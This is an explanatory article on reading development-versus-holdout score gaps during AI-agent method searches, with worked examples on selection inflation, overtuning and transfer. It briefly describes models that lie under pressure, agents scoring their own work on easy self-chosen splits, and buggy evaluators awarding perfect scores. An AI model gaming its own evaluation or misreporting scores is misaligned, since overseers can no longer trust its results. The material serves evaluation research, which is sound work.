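# Tracking distant-holdout scores during an automated search for methods

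## The search loop and the sealed distant holdout

An automated method search tries many candidate methods, scores each one and keeps the best. In its older form, hyperparameter optimisation, a program tunes a fixed list of settings in a machine-learning model. In recent years the searcher has often been an AI agent, a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the results. Such an agent can try any method it can write down, and researchers have applied agents to training recipes, stock-trading signals and economic forecasts.

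A score on a fixed set of tests guides the search. A higher score matters only if the method also works outside that set, and a long search can find methods that do well on those tests and little else. The usual safeguard is a holdout, a second set of tests that the search doesn't use. A holdout can come from the same source as the first set, but a distant holdout comes from a quite different one. Scoring each new best method on a distant holdout, rather than only the last, gives a curve that may rise, level off or fall while the search score keeps rising.

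### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer has a small language model that lies under pressure. For example, it says a certain watch isn't waterproof when asked neutrally, but says it is when told that a sale depends on the answer. The developer wants a training recipe that makes the model more honest, meaning a set of training examples, a training objective, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer gives an agent the job of finding a recipe that raises the model's score, which is the percentage of honest answers on a benchmark of a few hundred questions that apply pressure. The model scores 50 before any training.

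Each turn, the agent reads the log of earlier recipes and their scores, then proposes a new recipe, such as training the model to give the same answers under pressure that it gives without it. The agent runs the training, and a separate program, the evaluator, puts the benchmark questions to the trained model and returns a score, say 54. The agent logs the score and keeps the recipe if it beats the best so far. Otherwise, it goes back to the best one. It bases its next proposal on what happened. For example, if the trained model now contradicts customers even when they are right, the next recipe might add examples in which the customer's claim is true.

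In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) wrote this routine as a seven-line algorithm with four ingredients: written instructions, an evaluator that the agent may not change, one script that it may change, and a log of every attempt. Three runs tried 661 ways of combining economic forecasts. The honesty example also has a real counterpart, one of the ten searches that Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents built on a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic says that search made more than 150 attempts.

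The *development set* consists of the benchmarks whose scores the agent sees and tries to raise. The *incumbent* is the method with the best development score so far. The term comes from hyperparameter optimisation. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) define it in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* as the best-scoring configuration tried up to a given point.

The incumbent's development score cannot fall, because a worse candidate never replaces a better one. As *VISTA* (2026), a study of self-improving embodied agents, points out, this does not mean that every revision helped. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes the typical curve as a staircase, mostly flat with an occasional jump. The incumbent's holdout score can rise or fall, but it changes only at these jumps, when a new method takes over. A search of 150 recipes may therefore leave only ten or twenty distinct methods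 to plot on the holdout curve.

*Search budget* is the amount of searching the agent has done, measured in scored methods, hours or compute. Two searches with the same budget in one unit can differ widely in another. Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Research*, gave nine language models ten iterations on each of fifty tasks of building stock-trading signals. Ten iterations cost about 117 yuan per task with Claude Opus 5 and just over 3 yuan with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Because the same search can look slow in one unit and quick in another, readers can learn little from a holdout curve unless they know which unit its horizontal axis uses.

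### Near and far holdouts

A *near holdout* consists of unseen examples from the same source as the development set. The developer could shuffle the pressured questions, give half to the evaluator and keep the rest sealed. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) did this for eight machine-learning tasks in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. For the image benchmark CIFAR-10, they set aside 5,000 images to guide the search and another 5,000 to check each new incumbent afterwards.

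A *far holdout* consists of unseen tests from a different dataset, task format, domain or model. For the honesty recipe, it might be a long negotiation in which the model earns a commission by hiding a defect. The setting is new, but the temptation should be of the same kind. Chen and colleagues explicitly require the held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the development set while drawing on a different distribution. They consider lying under pressure and lying on instruction to be different mechanisms, so a fix for the first may not carry over to the second. A developer who tested a pressure recipe on instructed lying would therefore learn little about whether the recipe generalises. For their deception search, Chen and colleagues drew the development set from MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure, and used DeceptionBench, a separate dataset that frames the incentive to deceive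 differently, as the held-out test.

Some holdouts are more distant than others. For power seeking, Chen and colleagues held out unseen games from the same text-adventure benchmark that the agents were already optimizing for, which is much closer to a near holdout than DeceptionBench is. Deng and colleagues used a later stretch of the same stock market, and Shin used later quarters of the same economic series. These later-period holdouts fall between near and distant, because the data source stays the same while the conditions behind the data change.

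The *gap* is the development score minus the holdout score of the same method. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, calls it the generalization gap, and Schneider and colleagues call it meta-overfitting. Bertran and colleagues measure error rather than score, so they reverse the order and subtract the measured validation error from the true error.

Subtracting one score from the other makes sense only on a common scale. Two honesty benchmarks may both report percentages and still differ in how hard a point is to earn. Chen and colleagues therefore convert each score into *headroom closed*, the share of the distance to perfection that a method covers:

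headroom closed = (score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

A ten-point gain closes two thirds of the headroom if the starting score is 85, but only an eighth if it is 20.

### What "sealed" demands

A holdout is *sealed* if the agent never sees it and nobody uses it to guide the search, stop it or select from its results. Chen and colleagues kept the agent out by storing the held-out data under a separate user account that only the evaluator could read, so the seal depended on file permissions rather than on the agent's behavior. Shin went further and assembled the holdout only after the searches had ended, but admits that the language model may still have learned about the holdout period from its own training.

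Keeping the results out of everyone's decisions is harder, and the breaches can look like good practice. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, built an agent system that searches on development scores but promotes a candidate to current best only if it also improves on a held-out evaluation. This is a sensible guard against false progress, but every promotion reveals a little about the held-out tests, and the rest of the search builds on what was promoted. The holdout is therefore not sealed, because it helps steer the search. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, give the general principle that held-out results become part of the feedback once they guide a revision, and the revised method then needs a fresh holdout.

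Using the distant holdout to select a method at the very end of the search also breaks the seal. Chen and colleagues took the leading methods on their leaderboard and carried forward the one with the highest held-out score, and they state explicitly that the held-out benchmark served as a validation set for this choice. The developer in the honesty example would also break the seal by watching the distant-holdout score and stopping the search on the day it peaked.

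Developers can still score a sealed holdout often. Shin's rule is to score it once, after the search. Deng and colleagues froze the incumbent after every iteration and scored each one, but the agent never saw those results and did not know how long the search would last. Both approaches keep the holdout sealed because no holdout results reach the search. A cautious developer can save every incumbent and score them all after the search ends, which gives the full curve and is as strict as Shin's rule.

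### Two histories with the same ending

Suppose the search for an honesty recipe ends with a development score of 80 and a far score of 50. At the start, the developer scored the untrained model at 50 and 20. At least two quite different histories fit these numbers.

| Incumbent | Development score | Far score, steady history | Gap | Far score, peaked history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
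| Midway | 65 | 35 | 30 | 60 | 5 |
| Final | 80 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

In the steady history, each gain on the development set came with an equal gain on the far tests, and both scores rose by 30 points in total. In the peaked history, the far score reached 60 when the development score was 65. As the development score rose another 15 points, honesty on the far tests fell by 10 points, so the developer would have done better to keep the recipe from midway through the search.

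The two histories have the same starting and final measurements and differ only in the middle row. A developer who has only the first and last measurements would see a gap of 30 both times and might reasonably conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

Schneider and colleagues have a measure for what the final gap misses. They call it overtuning, and in terms of scores it reads:

overtuning = best holdout score of any incumbent so far − holdout score of the current incumbent

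Overtuning is 0 in the steady history and 10 points in the peaked one, a quarter of the 40 points the far score had gained at its best. When Schneider and colleagues re-analysed large archives of hyperparameter searches, they found no overtuning in about 60% of the runs that had measurably improved the test score. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on the test than the first configuration tried. Their holdouts were near ones and their searchers were simple programs, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents and far holdouts. They do show that holdout scores sometimes fall during ordinary searches.

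Published agent studies often report distant-holdout scores only from the end of the search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents looking for ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. On chat data, the agents reached a score of 0.97, where 1 means that the strong model performs as well as if it had learnt from correct answers. Anthropic then tried the two best methods on mathematics and coding tasks from outside the search. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding; the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. These holdout scores are useful, but they don't show whether an earlier, less polished method would have beaten 0.47 on coding, because no scores are reported for earlier methods.

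Ding and colleagues did plot the intermediate points against hours of searching, and one of their curves resembles the peaked history. Their agents chose training data for a mathematics model, with the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, as the development set and the 2025 edition as the holdout. This holdout is fairly near, since it is the same exam a year later. The score was the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three runs. The holdout score fell from a peak of 46.67% to 41.11% at the end, while the development score rose from 47.78% to 54.44%, so the gap grew from about 1 percentage point to about 13.

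The search ended with a score of 41.11%, compared with 33.33% for randomly chosen data. Someone who saw only these two scores would correctly call the search a success, but wouldn't know that it had achieved a larger gain earlier. The evidence for the decline is thin, however, because the exam has 30 problems and the drop amounts to five problems in total across all three runs.

### The rule under examination

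Reading the gap's history rather than its final size has a well-known precedent. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had been tuning against for almost ten years. Models lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test set. The drop could have occurred because years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, or because the new images were a little harder.

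Recht and colleagues saw no clear way to separate these explanations for a single model. Comparing successive models helps because the later ones were presumably tuned more. If tuning caused the loss, accuracy on the new images should level off or even drop as accuracy on the old ones kept rising. Instead, each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and they concluded that harder images explained most of the loss. In this case, people across a whole field carried out the search, and the researchers made the new tests as similar to the old ones as they could. They plotted accuracy on the new tests against accuracy on the old ones, with no measure of search budget.

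The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for agents and distant holdouts. A gap between development and holdout scores that widens as the search budget grows is a sign of overfitting to the development set. A constant gap is consistent with a fixed domain limit, where the distant tests are harder, or require something the recipe does not supply, and this lowers holdout scores by the same amount throughout the search.

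There are reasons to expect the gap between development and holdout scores to widen. Part of any winner's development score is luck, because the search picks the highest score, and *AIRA_2* treats overfitting as inevitable when a long search keeps reusing one validation set. Bertran and colleagues, however, start from the observation that researchers have reused benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting.

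Under the rule, the constant gap of 30 in the steady history indicates a domain limit, and the growth of the gap from 5 to 30 in the second half of the peaked history indicates overfitting. Both conclusions are right for these invented numbers, but the rule needs qualification for measured curves.

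## How picking the best of many noisy scores opens a gap

A benchmark score is an estimate that depends on which questions are in the set. A model that answers honestly 70% of the time might score 67 or 74 on a particular set of 200 questions. A search keeps the method with the highest score, and that score is probably due in part to luck. The luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so the incumbent tends to score lower on the holdout than on the development set. *Selection inflation* is the part of the incumbent's development score that comes from this luck. It grows as the agent tries more methods, so the gap can widen even when nothing has gone wrong in the search.

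### How large the luck gets

Write each development score as

observed score = true quality + noise

True quality is the score the method would get on an endless supply of questions from the same source. The noise averages zero and has standard deviation σ. When the score is the share of n independent questions answered correctly, σ = √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true quality. With 200 questions and a true quality of 70%, σ is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points.

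Suppose the agent tries k methods that are all equally good. Only noise separates them, so the winner is the method with the largest noise, and the expected inflation is the average size of the largest of k noise terms. A short argument puts a ceiling on it. For any positive number t, exp(t × largest noise) is one of the k terms exp(t × noise), so it cannot exceed their sum. If the noise is normal, each term averages exp(t²σ²/2), and the sum averages k times that. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

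expected largest noise ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, which gives

expected inflation ≤ σ√(2 ln k)

For the test with 200 questions, the ceiling and the expected inflation under independent normal noise are as follows.

| Methods tried (k) | Expected inflation, points | Ceiling σ√(2 ln k), points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
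| 150 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 12.0 |

A developer whose agent tried 150 variations with no real effect on a recipe whose true score is 70 should expect a best score of nearly 79. The first ten trials add 5 points of inflation, and the next 990 add only 5.5, so if the gap widens somewhat over the first few dozen trials, that is weak evidence of anything except luck. Using a larger test reduces the inflation more than shortening the search does, because quadrupling the number of questions halves σ.

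Training adds noise to the scores, as does the choice of questions. Because training is partly random, the same recipe can produce a better or worse model on a second run, so an agent that re-runs a recipe gets another chance at a lucky score without improving the recipe.

### Shared questions and real differences

The table assumes that each method's luck is independent of the others'. In most searches, every method answers the same development questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores go up together, and this shared luck has no effect on which method wins. For two methods a and b,

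variance(a − b) = variance(a) + variance(b) − 2 × covariance(a, b)

so the more their errors move together, the less noise there is in the comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, use this result to justify scoring every candidate on one fixed set of questions. Their program, BudgetAPO, is a prompt optimiser, which means that it searches for the wording of instructions that makes a language model score highest. When they drew new questions at every step instead, the average test score over seven benchmarks fell from 71.6 to 70.2, although it rose on two of the seven.

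If the errors of any two equally good methods have correlation ρ, selection inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Successive recipes in a search are often small edits of each other, so ρ can be high. If any two recipes get different results on only 10 of the 200 questions, ρ is about 0.88, and the expected inflation after 150 trials falls from 8.6 points to 3.0.

The shared luck still affects the gap because it moves all the development scores up or down together, typically by about 3 points in this example. This shift is the same in every trial, so an easy or hard draw of development questions can produce a constant gap on a near holdout even without a domain limit.

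Methods also differ in real quality. Suppose that their true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and that the noise is independent. On average, luck then accounts for this share of any method's observed lead over the average method:

share due to luck = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

If τ equals σ, half of the winner's lead on the development set is luck. After 150 trials, the winner should lead the average by about 12 points on the development set and about 6 on new questions. If τ is twice σ, a fifth of the lead is luck, and the winner should lead by about 19 points on the development set and 15 on new questions.

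The real and lucky parts of the lead grow in proportion as k increases. In this model, the holdout score rises on average throughout the search even as the gap widens, so searching longer does not make the chosen method worse on average. A widening gap is therefore not enough to show overfitting, at least if "overfitting" is meant as a reason to stop. Overtuning, the measure that Schneider and colleagues use, is above zero only when the holdout score has fallen from its peak. This can still happen by chance in a single search, since a slightly worse method sometimes gets a lucky score and replaces a better one.

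A fall in the average holdout score needs another cause. One possibility is that some scores are much less reliable than others. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred contains a bug that gives it a perfect development score, and that these candidates are otherwise no better than average. Once the search hits one, no later candidate can beat its score, so it remains the incumbent and the holdout score drops back to average. The chance that this has happened is about 10% after ten trials and 78% after 150.

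### When each trial depends on earlier scores

The slow growth of √(2 ln k) applies to methods that don't depend on the development scores. But an agent reads its earlier scores before it writes the next method, and each score carries a little information about the development questions. In the worst case, the agent builds that information into its methods, and the gap grows much faster.

Dwork and colleagues (2015) analysed this problem for statistical analysis in general, and Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed it for competition leaderboards. With n test items, the largest error among the scores of k methods grows roughly as √(ln k/n) if the methods are fixed in advance, but it can grow as √(k/n) if each method can depend on the scores of the earlier ones.

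Blum and Hardt's attack on a leaderboard shows how selecting on noisy scores can open a gap between development scores and accuracy on new questions. Suppose an attacker submits random answer sheets for a development set of 200 yes-or-no questions. Each sheet scores close to 50%. The attacker then flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which raises the average score across all the sheets to about 52.8%. Finally, the attacker submits a sheet that gives the majority answer to each question. With 150 random sheets, the best single sheet would score about 59% and the majority sheet about 76%. With 1,000 random sheets, they would score about 61% and 96%. The expected score of every sheet on new questions is still 50%.

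An honest agent may unintentionally do something similar on a small scale when it combines parts of methods that happened to score well. The worst case is much milder if the search receives a result only when a method clearly beats the best score so far, or if the final method has a short description. The theory leaves a wide range between the two growth rates, and only measuring real searches can show where agents fall in it.

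### AIRA and the question of what caused the decline

The best-known dispute over this concerns MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Toledo and colleagues (2025) ran the agent system AIRA on it and reported that extended searches did worse on the test data. Choosing each final entry by its test score rather than its validation score would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. They attributed the problem to overfitting.

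Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, suspected the way the agents scored their work. In the older setup, each agent chose its own validation split and reported its own score on it. Candidates were therefore scored on different examples, and one could win because its split was easy. There were also bugs of the kind described above, including evaluation code that gave a perfect score whatever the data.

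Their new system split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. A separate program scored the candidates, and the agents saw the scores but never the labels. The experiment covered 30 competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. The outcome was the final entry's percentile rank on the competition's leaderboard, based on its test score. The test data are near holdouts because they come from the same competition. The horizontal axis is time.

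| Hours of search | Fixed, hidden scoring | Self-reported scoring | Fixed, hidden scoring, but every attempt starts from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 54.7 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 64.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 65.2 |

The standard errors are between 3.4 and 4.3 points. Test performance kept rising under the fixed scoring and stalled under self-reporting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the self-reported curve as peaking early and then degrading, but the drop from 24 to 72 hours is half a point, far too small to distinguish from no change. They also report in the text that the new protocol gained 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, but their table implies gains of 15.0 and 19.7.

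Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested for memorisation directly by choosing the final entries in two ways, once using the data that had guided the search and once using the 10% that the search had never touched. If the agents had been fitting quirks of the search data, entries chosen on that data should have done worse on the test as the search went on. Instead, those entries kept improving, and the two ways of choosing gave almost the same results. The researchers conclude that evaluation noise, not memorisation, caused the earlier decline.

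The comparison between the two ways of choosing is fairly strong evidence, because the searches were the same and only the final choice differed. The comparison with self-reporting supports the broader conclusion that the new protocol works, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the protocol changed who computed the score, whether the split stayed fixed, whether the agents could see the labels and which data decided the final choice. A fixed split would probably help by itself, since all candidates would share the luck of one split instead of each getting its own. The averages over 30 competitions could also hide a decline in a few of them, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that true overfitting may appear when agents get more compute.

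The last column of the table is relevant to the worst-case theory because it covers runs where the agents began every attempt without any memory of earlier ones, so earlier scores couldn't influence later methods. Test performance barely changed after 24 hours in those runs, but it rose by another 4 points in the full system, where new methods built on the high scorers. With these agents and budgets, learning from earlier scores seems to have produced much more real improvement than false progress.

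### Prompt searches with small validation sets

Prompt optimisers are a second case, because their validation sets are often tiny, which makes σ large. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) audited several of them by building a deliberately simple rival. The rival repeatedly shows a language model a few random examples, asks for a prompt and scores that prompt on a fixed set of 15 to 50 validation questions, then keeps the best prompt. Earlier scores don't influence later prompts, so this is almost pure selection.

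Chen then gave the simple optimiser a larger budget on three tasks, using the language models Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. The budget is a number of rollouts, and each validation question answered or prompt written counts as one rollout. The holdouts are the tasks' own test sets.

On HoVer, which asks whether a claim is supported by several documents, a search of 620 rollouts gave test scores of 44.00 for Qwen3-8B and 45.67 for GPT-4.1-mini. With 7,068 rollouts, the scores rose to 56.67 and 54.67, and the gaps between validation and test were at most 3.3 points. On HotpotQA, a question-answering task that also uses several documents, going from 1,020 to 6,120 rollouts raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 59.00 to 63.67, but Qwen3-8B's barely changed, going from 61.33 to 60.33.

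On LiveBench-Math, by contrast, tripling the budget to 1,860 rollouts raised validation accuracy and lowered test accuracy, leaving gaps of 20.95 and 13.50 points. This looks like the peaked history from the honesty example, but each figure comes from a single run of the search. Pure selection among similar candidates shouldn't lower true quality on average, but it can easily do so in one run, when a lucky prompt replaces a better one. A few repeats would be needed to distinguish this from a peaked history.

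The HoVer gaps are surprisingly small. Chen's formula for the budget implies that at least 186 prompts were each scored on at most 37 questions. If those prompts had been equally good and the noise in their scores independent, luck should have inflated the winner's score by more than 20 points, but most of that inflation doesn't appear in the gaps. The prompts may have made largely the same errors, some may have been much better than others, or the validation questions may have been harder than the test questions, which would have hidden part of the inflation. The size of the gap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

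IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact formatting instructions, presents the opposite puzzle. GPT-4.1-mini reached 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test, a gap of 45.2 points. Chen attributes gaps like this to a winner's curse, another name for selection inflation. But the budget fits 20 prompts scored on 30 questions each, and 20 equally good prompts would give only about 17 points of inflation. Liu and colleagues, who also used IFBench, took their validation questions from a separate training collection and their test questions from the benchmark itself. If Chen did the same, much of the gap probably existed before the search began, because the test questions were harder. IFBench would then be an exception among these near holdouts. The original prompt's validation score would help settle this, because that prompt was not selected and its score therefore has no selection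 inflation.

Chen's results on the AIME mathematics exam fit the theory better. With Qwen3-8B and a random sample of 15 validation problems, the best prompt scored 66.7% on validation and 55.3% on the test. With all 45 validation problems, the best prompt scored 55.6% and 53.3%. Using the larger set removed most of the gap but hardly changed the test score. The choice of the 15 problems also mattered. Using the first 15 on the list gave 73.3% on validation but only 46.0% on the test.

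### How much of the winner's lead survives

Liu and colleagues checked how much of a winning prompt's lead remains on unused questions. BudgetAPO normally scores its prompts on 10 to 25 questions, aiming for a standard error of about 10 points. With that much noise, 80% of the observed lead would be due to luck even if the true spread between prompts were 5 points.

For each of 35 combinations of model and benchmark, they took up to 12 of the best-scoring prompts from one search, added the original prompt and the final choice if these were missing, and scored them all on the same 40 test questions. The chosen prompt beat its group's average by a median of 1.7 points and came out ahead in 24 of the 35 cases. This edge is small, but the comparison is hard because most of the group had already scored well in the search. The chosen prompt beat the original by a median of 2.4 points. The median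 rank correlation between search scores and test scores was only 0.20.

The gap can widen while a method is improving, as happened in one HotpotQA search. The original prompt scored 46.9% on the search questions and 50.6% on the test, and the final prompt scored 71.4% and 68.9%. The gap (search score minus test score) rose by 6.2 points, from −3.7 to +2.5, but the test score rose by 18.3 points, so it would have been a mistake to stop the search because the gap was growing.

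BudgetAPO's average test score neither rose steadily nor clearly declined as its budget grew. With the model GPT-OSS-20B, the score was 67.0 at 150 model calls, between 65.0 and 66.4 at budgets from 200 to 450 calls, and 65.2 at 500. These scores suggest a plateau, though they come from separate searches at each budget rather than from successive incumbents of one search.

### Drops of two tasks

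A drop from development score to final score can be too small to be evidence of selection inflation. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to improve a fixed language model by writing training data for it. Each agent chose its best model by a selection score, and an official evaluation followed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, one agent's score fell from 7.87% to 5.62% and another's from 14.61% to 12.36%, a difference of two solved tasks in each case.

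| Agent | Tasks solved at selection | Tasks solved officially |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra | 13 | 11 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | 18 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 5 | 9 |

The other two agents gained four tasks each, so the total rose from 39 to 43, whereas selection inflation would make it fall on average. If all tasks were equally hard, two runs of a model that solves between 7 and 13 of them would typically differ by three or four tasks by chance. Tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the typical difference somewhat smaller, but a drop of two is still unremarkable.

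Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the official evaluation also used the same tasks as the selection score, only in fresh environments. It therefore isn't even a near holdout. It can reveal luck in a particular run, but any fitting to the choice of tasks would raise both scores.

Another figure from Meng and colleagues sounds more worrying than it is. Across their six benchmarks, 23 searches continued after reaching their best selection score. Of these, 18 ended with an attempt that scored lower, and the other five ended with one that matched the peak. A tie was the best possible result, because no later attempt can beat the highest score of the whole search. Part of the peak was probably also luck, so a later method of equal quality would usually score below it. The figure describes the last method tried, not the incumbent, whose development score stayed at its peak.

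## How to read the gap with a near and a far holdout

A developer with only a far holdout can't tell overfitting to the development questions from real gains that fail to reach the new domain. A near holdout helps to separate the two, because the gap splits exactly into two parts:

development − far = (development − near) + (near − far)

The development–near gap measures overfitting to the particular examples, including selection inflation. The near–far gap compares two sets of questions that the search never used. At the start, this gap measures how much harder the far tests are for the untrained model. Any later growth in the gap measures how much of a real gain did not transfer across domains.

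In the honesty example, the near holdout is the sealed half of the pressured questions, and the far holdout is the negotiations. If each half has 200 questions and the model's true score is 70, the scores on the two halves typically differ by about 4.6 points by chance alone. Part of that chance difference is the same for all methods, so the change in the gap between development and near-holdout scores since the start of the search is better evidence of overfitting than the size of the gap.

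When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, they divided the loss of accuracy similarly, into an "adaptivity gap", a "distribution gap" and sampling error. They knew of no random portion of the original data that had been kept hidden, so they had to infer the adaptivity gap from the trend across many models. An agent's developer can measure it directly by splitting the questions before the search begins.

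### Four searches that differ only on the far tests

Suppose four searches start from the same untrained model, which scores 40 on both the development set and the near holdout, and 30 on the far holdout. All four end with scores of 80 on the development set and 76 on the near holdout, but their final scores on the far holdout are 66, 48, 30 and 22.

| | Far score | Development − near | Near − far | Whole gap | Transfer slope |
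|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of every search | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 | |
| Constant offset | 66 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Partial transfer | 48 | 4 | 28 | 32 | 0.5 |
| No transfer | 30 | 4 | 46 | 50 | 0 |
| Harmful specialisation | 22 | 4 | 54 | 58 | −0.22 |

The *transfer slope* is how much the far score rises for each point gained on the near holdout:

transfer slope = (final far − starting far) / (final near − starting near)

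The near score belongs in the denominator because 4 of the 40 points gained on the development set didn't hold up even on new questions of the same kind. Dividing by 40 would give a slope of 0.9 for the constant offset, which would wrongly suggest that some of the real gain had failed to transfer.

With a constant offset, the far tests are 10 points harder for both the untrained model and the final one, so all of the real gain carried over. With partial transfer, half of the real gain carried over, so the model is still more honest in negotiations than it was before training, and the developer has no reason to regret the search. With no transfer, the 36 points gained on the near holdout are real but make no difference to negotiations. With harmful specialisation, the model is less honest in negotiations than it was before training, and the developer shouldn't use the final recipe there.

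The whole gap widened in all four searches. A developer who applied the rule of thumb to it would diagnose overfitting to the development set every time, although that accounts for only 4 points in each case. The rest of the growth depends on the transfer slope:

growth of whole gap = growth of (development − near) + (1 − transfer slope) × near gain

For partial transfer, this gives 4 + 0.5 × 36 = 22 points, so the gap grows from 10 to 32. A slope calculated from the two ends of a search can hide a peak in the middle, just as the final gap can.

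### Widening gaps without overfitting

A transfer slope below 1 is enough to widen the gap, and the slope can be below 1 even if the recipe contains nothing specific to the development questions. For example, a long negotiation might require the model to remember a defect that the seller mentioned twenty messages earlier. A small model will fail some of those tests however honest it is, and an honesty recipe can't improve its memory. Its far score then rises more slowly than its near score.

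A far test near its ceiling has the same effect. Suppose a search raises the near score from 40 to 76 and the far score from 90 to 98. The near-minus-far gap rises 28 points, from −50 to −22, and the transfer slope is only 0.22. But the recipe removed 80% of the remaining failures on the far test and only 60% on the near one, so transfer was more than complete when measured as headroom closed. The true ceiling may also be below 100. If a tenth of the far test's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every far question correctly will score only about 90, even as its near score keeps climbing.

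### Steady gaps that hide overfitting

A constant gap can mislead if the starting method was already fitted to the development set. Suppose the developer starts from a published recipe instead of an untrained model, and the recipe's designers tuned it on the questions now in the development set. The recipe scores 60 on those questions and 50 on the near holdout. The search raises the scores to 80 and 70. The gap stays at 10, and all of it is overfitting that happened before the search.

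If the designers had tuned on the whole benchmark before the developer split it, the near holdout wouldn't reveal the overfitting. Scores on both halves would be inflated equally, so the development–near gap would be about zero. The overfitting would instead be part of the near–far gap, where it would look like a domain limit.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their evidence. Any tuning on a test set might lower accuracy on new data by a roughly constant amount, however long the tuning goes on. Early and late models would then lose the same amount, and the trend across models would show no sign of the problem. They say that testing for this probably requires a truly random sample from the original source, which a near holdout can supply.

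A shortcut that works on both tests is harder to detect. Suppose the honest answer always disappoints the customer, both in the pressured questions and in the negotiations. A model that learns to give bad news will gain on the development set, the near holdout and the far holdout. The transfer slope could be exactly 1 even though the model hasn't become more honest.

Image and text benchmarks often have this weakness, according to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derived conditions under which a change of domain exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut, and showed that near and far accuracy no longer rise together when those conditions hold. In most of the leading benchmarks they audited, the two did rise together, which suggests that the far data leave the shortcuts largely usable. A constant offset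 between near and far scores is therefore weak evidence against a shortcut unless the far test is designed to make the shortcut fail, for example by including customers who would be pleased by the truth.

### Specialisation or legitimate scope

A recipe that doesn't improve the far score may have specialised in the development domain, or it may have a narrower purpose than the far test assumes. Suppose two searches produce identical curves, with the far score staying at 30 in both. In one, the far test is a negotiation, and the recipe has only taught the model to recognise the benchmark's style of question. In the other, the far test includes an instruction to lie, which the recipe was never meant to address. A plateau on a broad behavioural audit is similarly ambiguous, because the audit covers faults that the search wasn't trying to fix.

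To separate the two cases, the developer needs evidence from outside the curve. The simplest evidence is a statement, written before the search, of what the method should cover. A series of far holdouts that change one thing at a time is more informative. The first might keep the sales setting and change only the format of the question, the next might move to medical advice, and the last might replace pressure with an instruction to lie. If the gains disappear as soon as the format changes, the recipe has specialised. If they last until the motive for lying changes, the gap looks more like a limit of the method's scope.

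Training a comparison model on examples from the far domain also helps. If even that model stays at 30, the test may be too hard or too insensitive for any recipe to show an effect. If it reaches 60, the search's recipe left room for improvement.

If the far score falls below its starting value, the recipe has made the model worse on the far holdout. A narrow purpose can explain why a recipe doesn't help elsewhere, but it doesn't make harm elsewhere acceptable. The developer might still use the recipe in a product that only answers sales questions, but would need to keep the resulting model out of negotiations.

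### "Constant" depends on the scale

Whether a gap is constant depends on how the developer measures it. One alternative to percentages is log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the far score is always 1 lower than the development score in log-odds, so the odds of a correct answer are lower by a factor of about 2.7. In percentages, the same offset looks like this.

| Development accuracy | Far accuracy | Gap, points |
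|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6 |
| 30% | 14% | 16 |
| 50% | 27% | 23 |
| 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 90% | 77% | 13 |

If a search raises development accuracy from 10% to 50%, the gap widens from 6 points to 23. If a search raises it from 50% to 90%, the gap shrinks from 23 points to 13. Someone applying the rule of thumb would read the first result as overfitting and the second as something better than a domain limit, although the relation between the two tests never changed.

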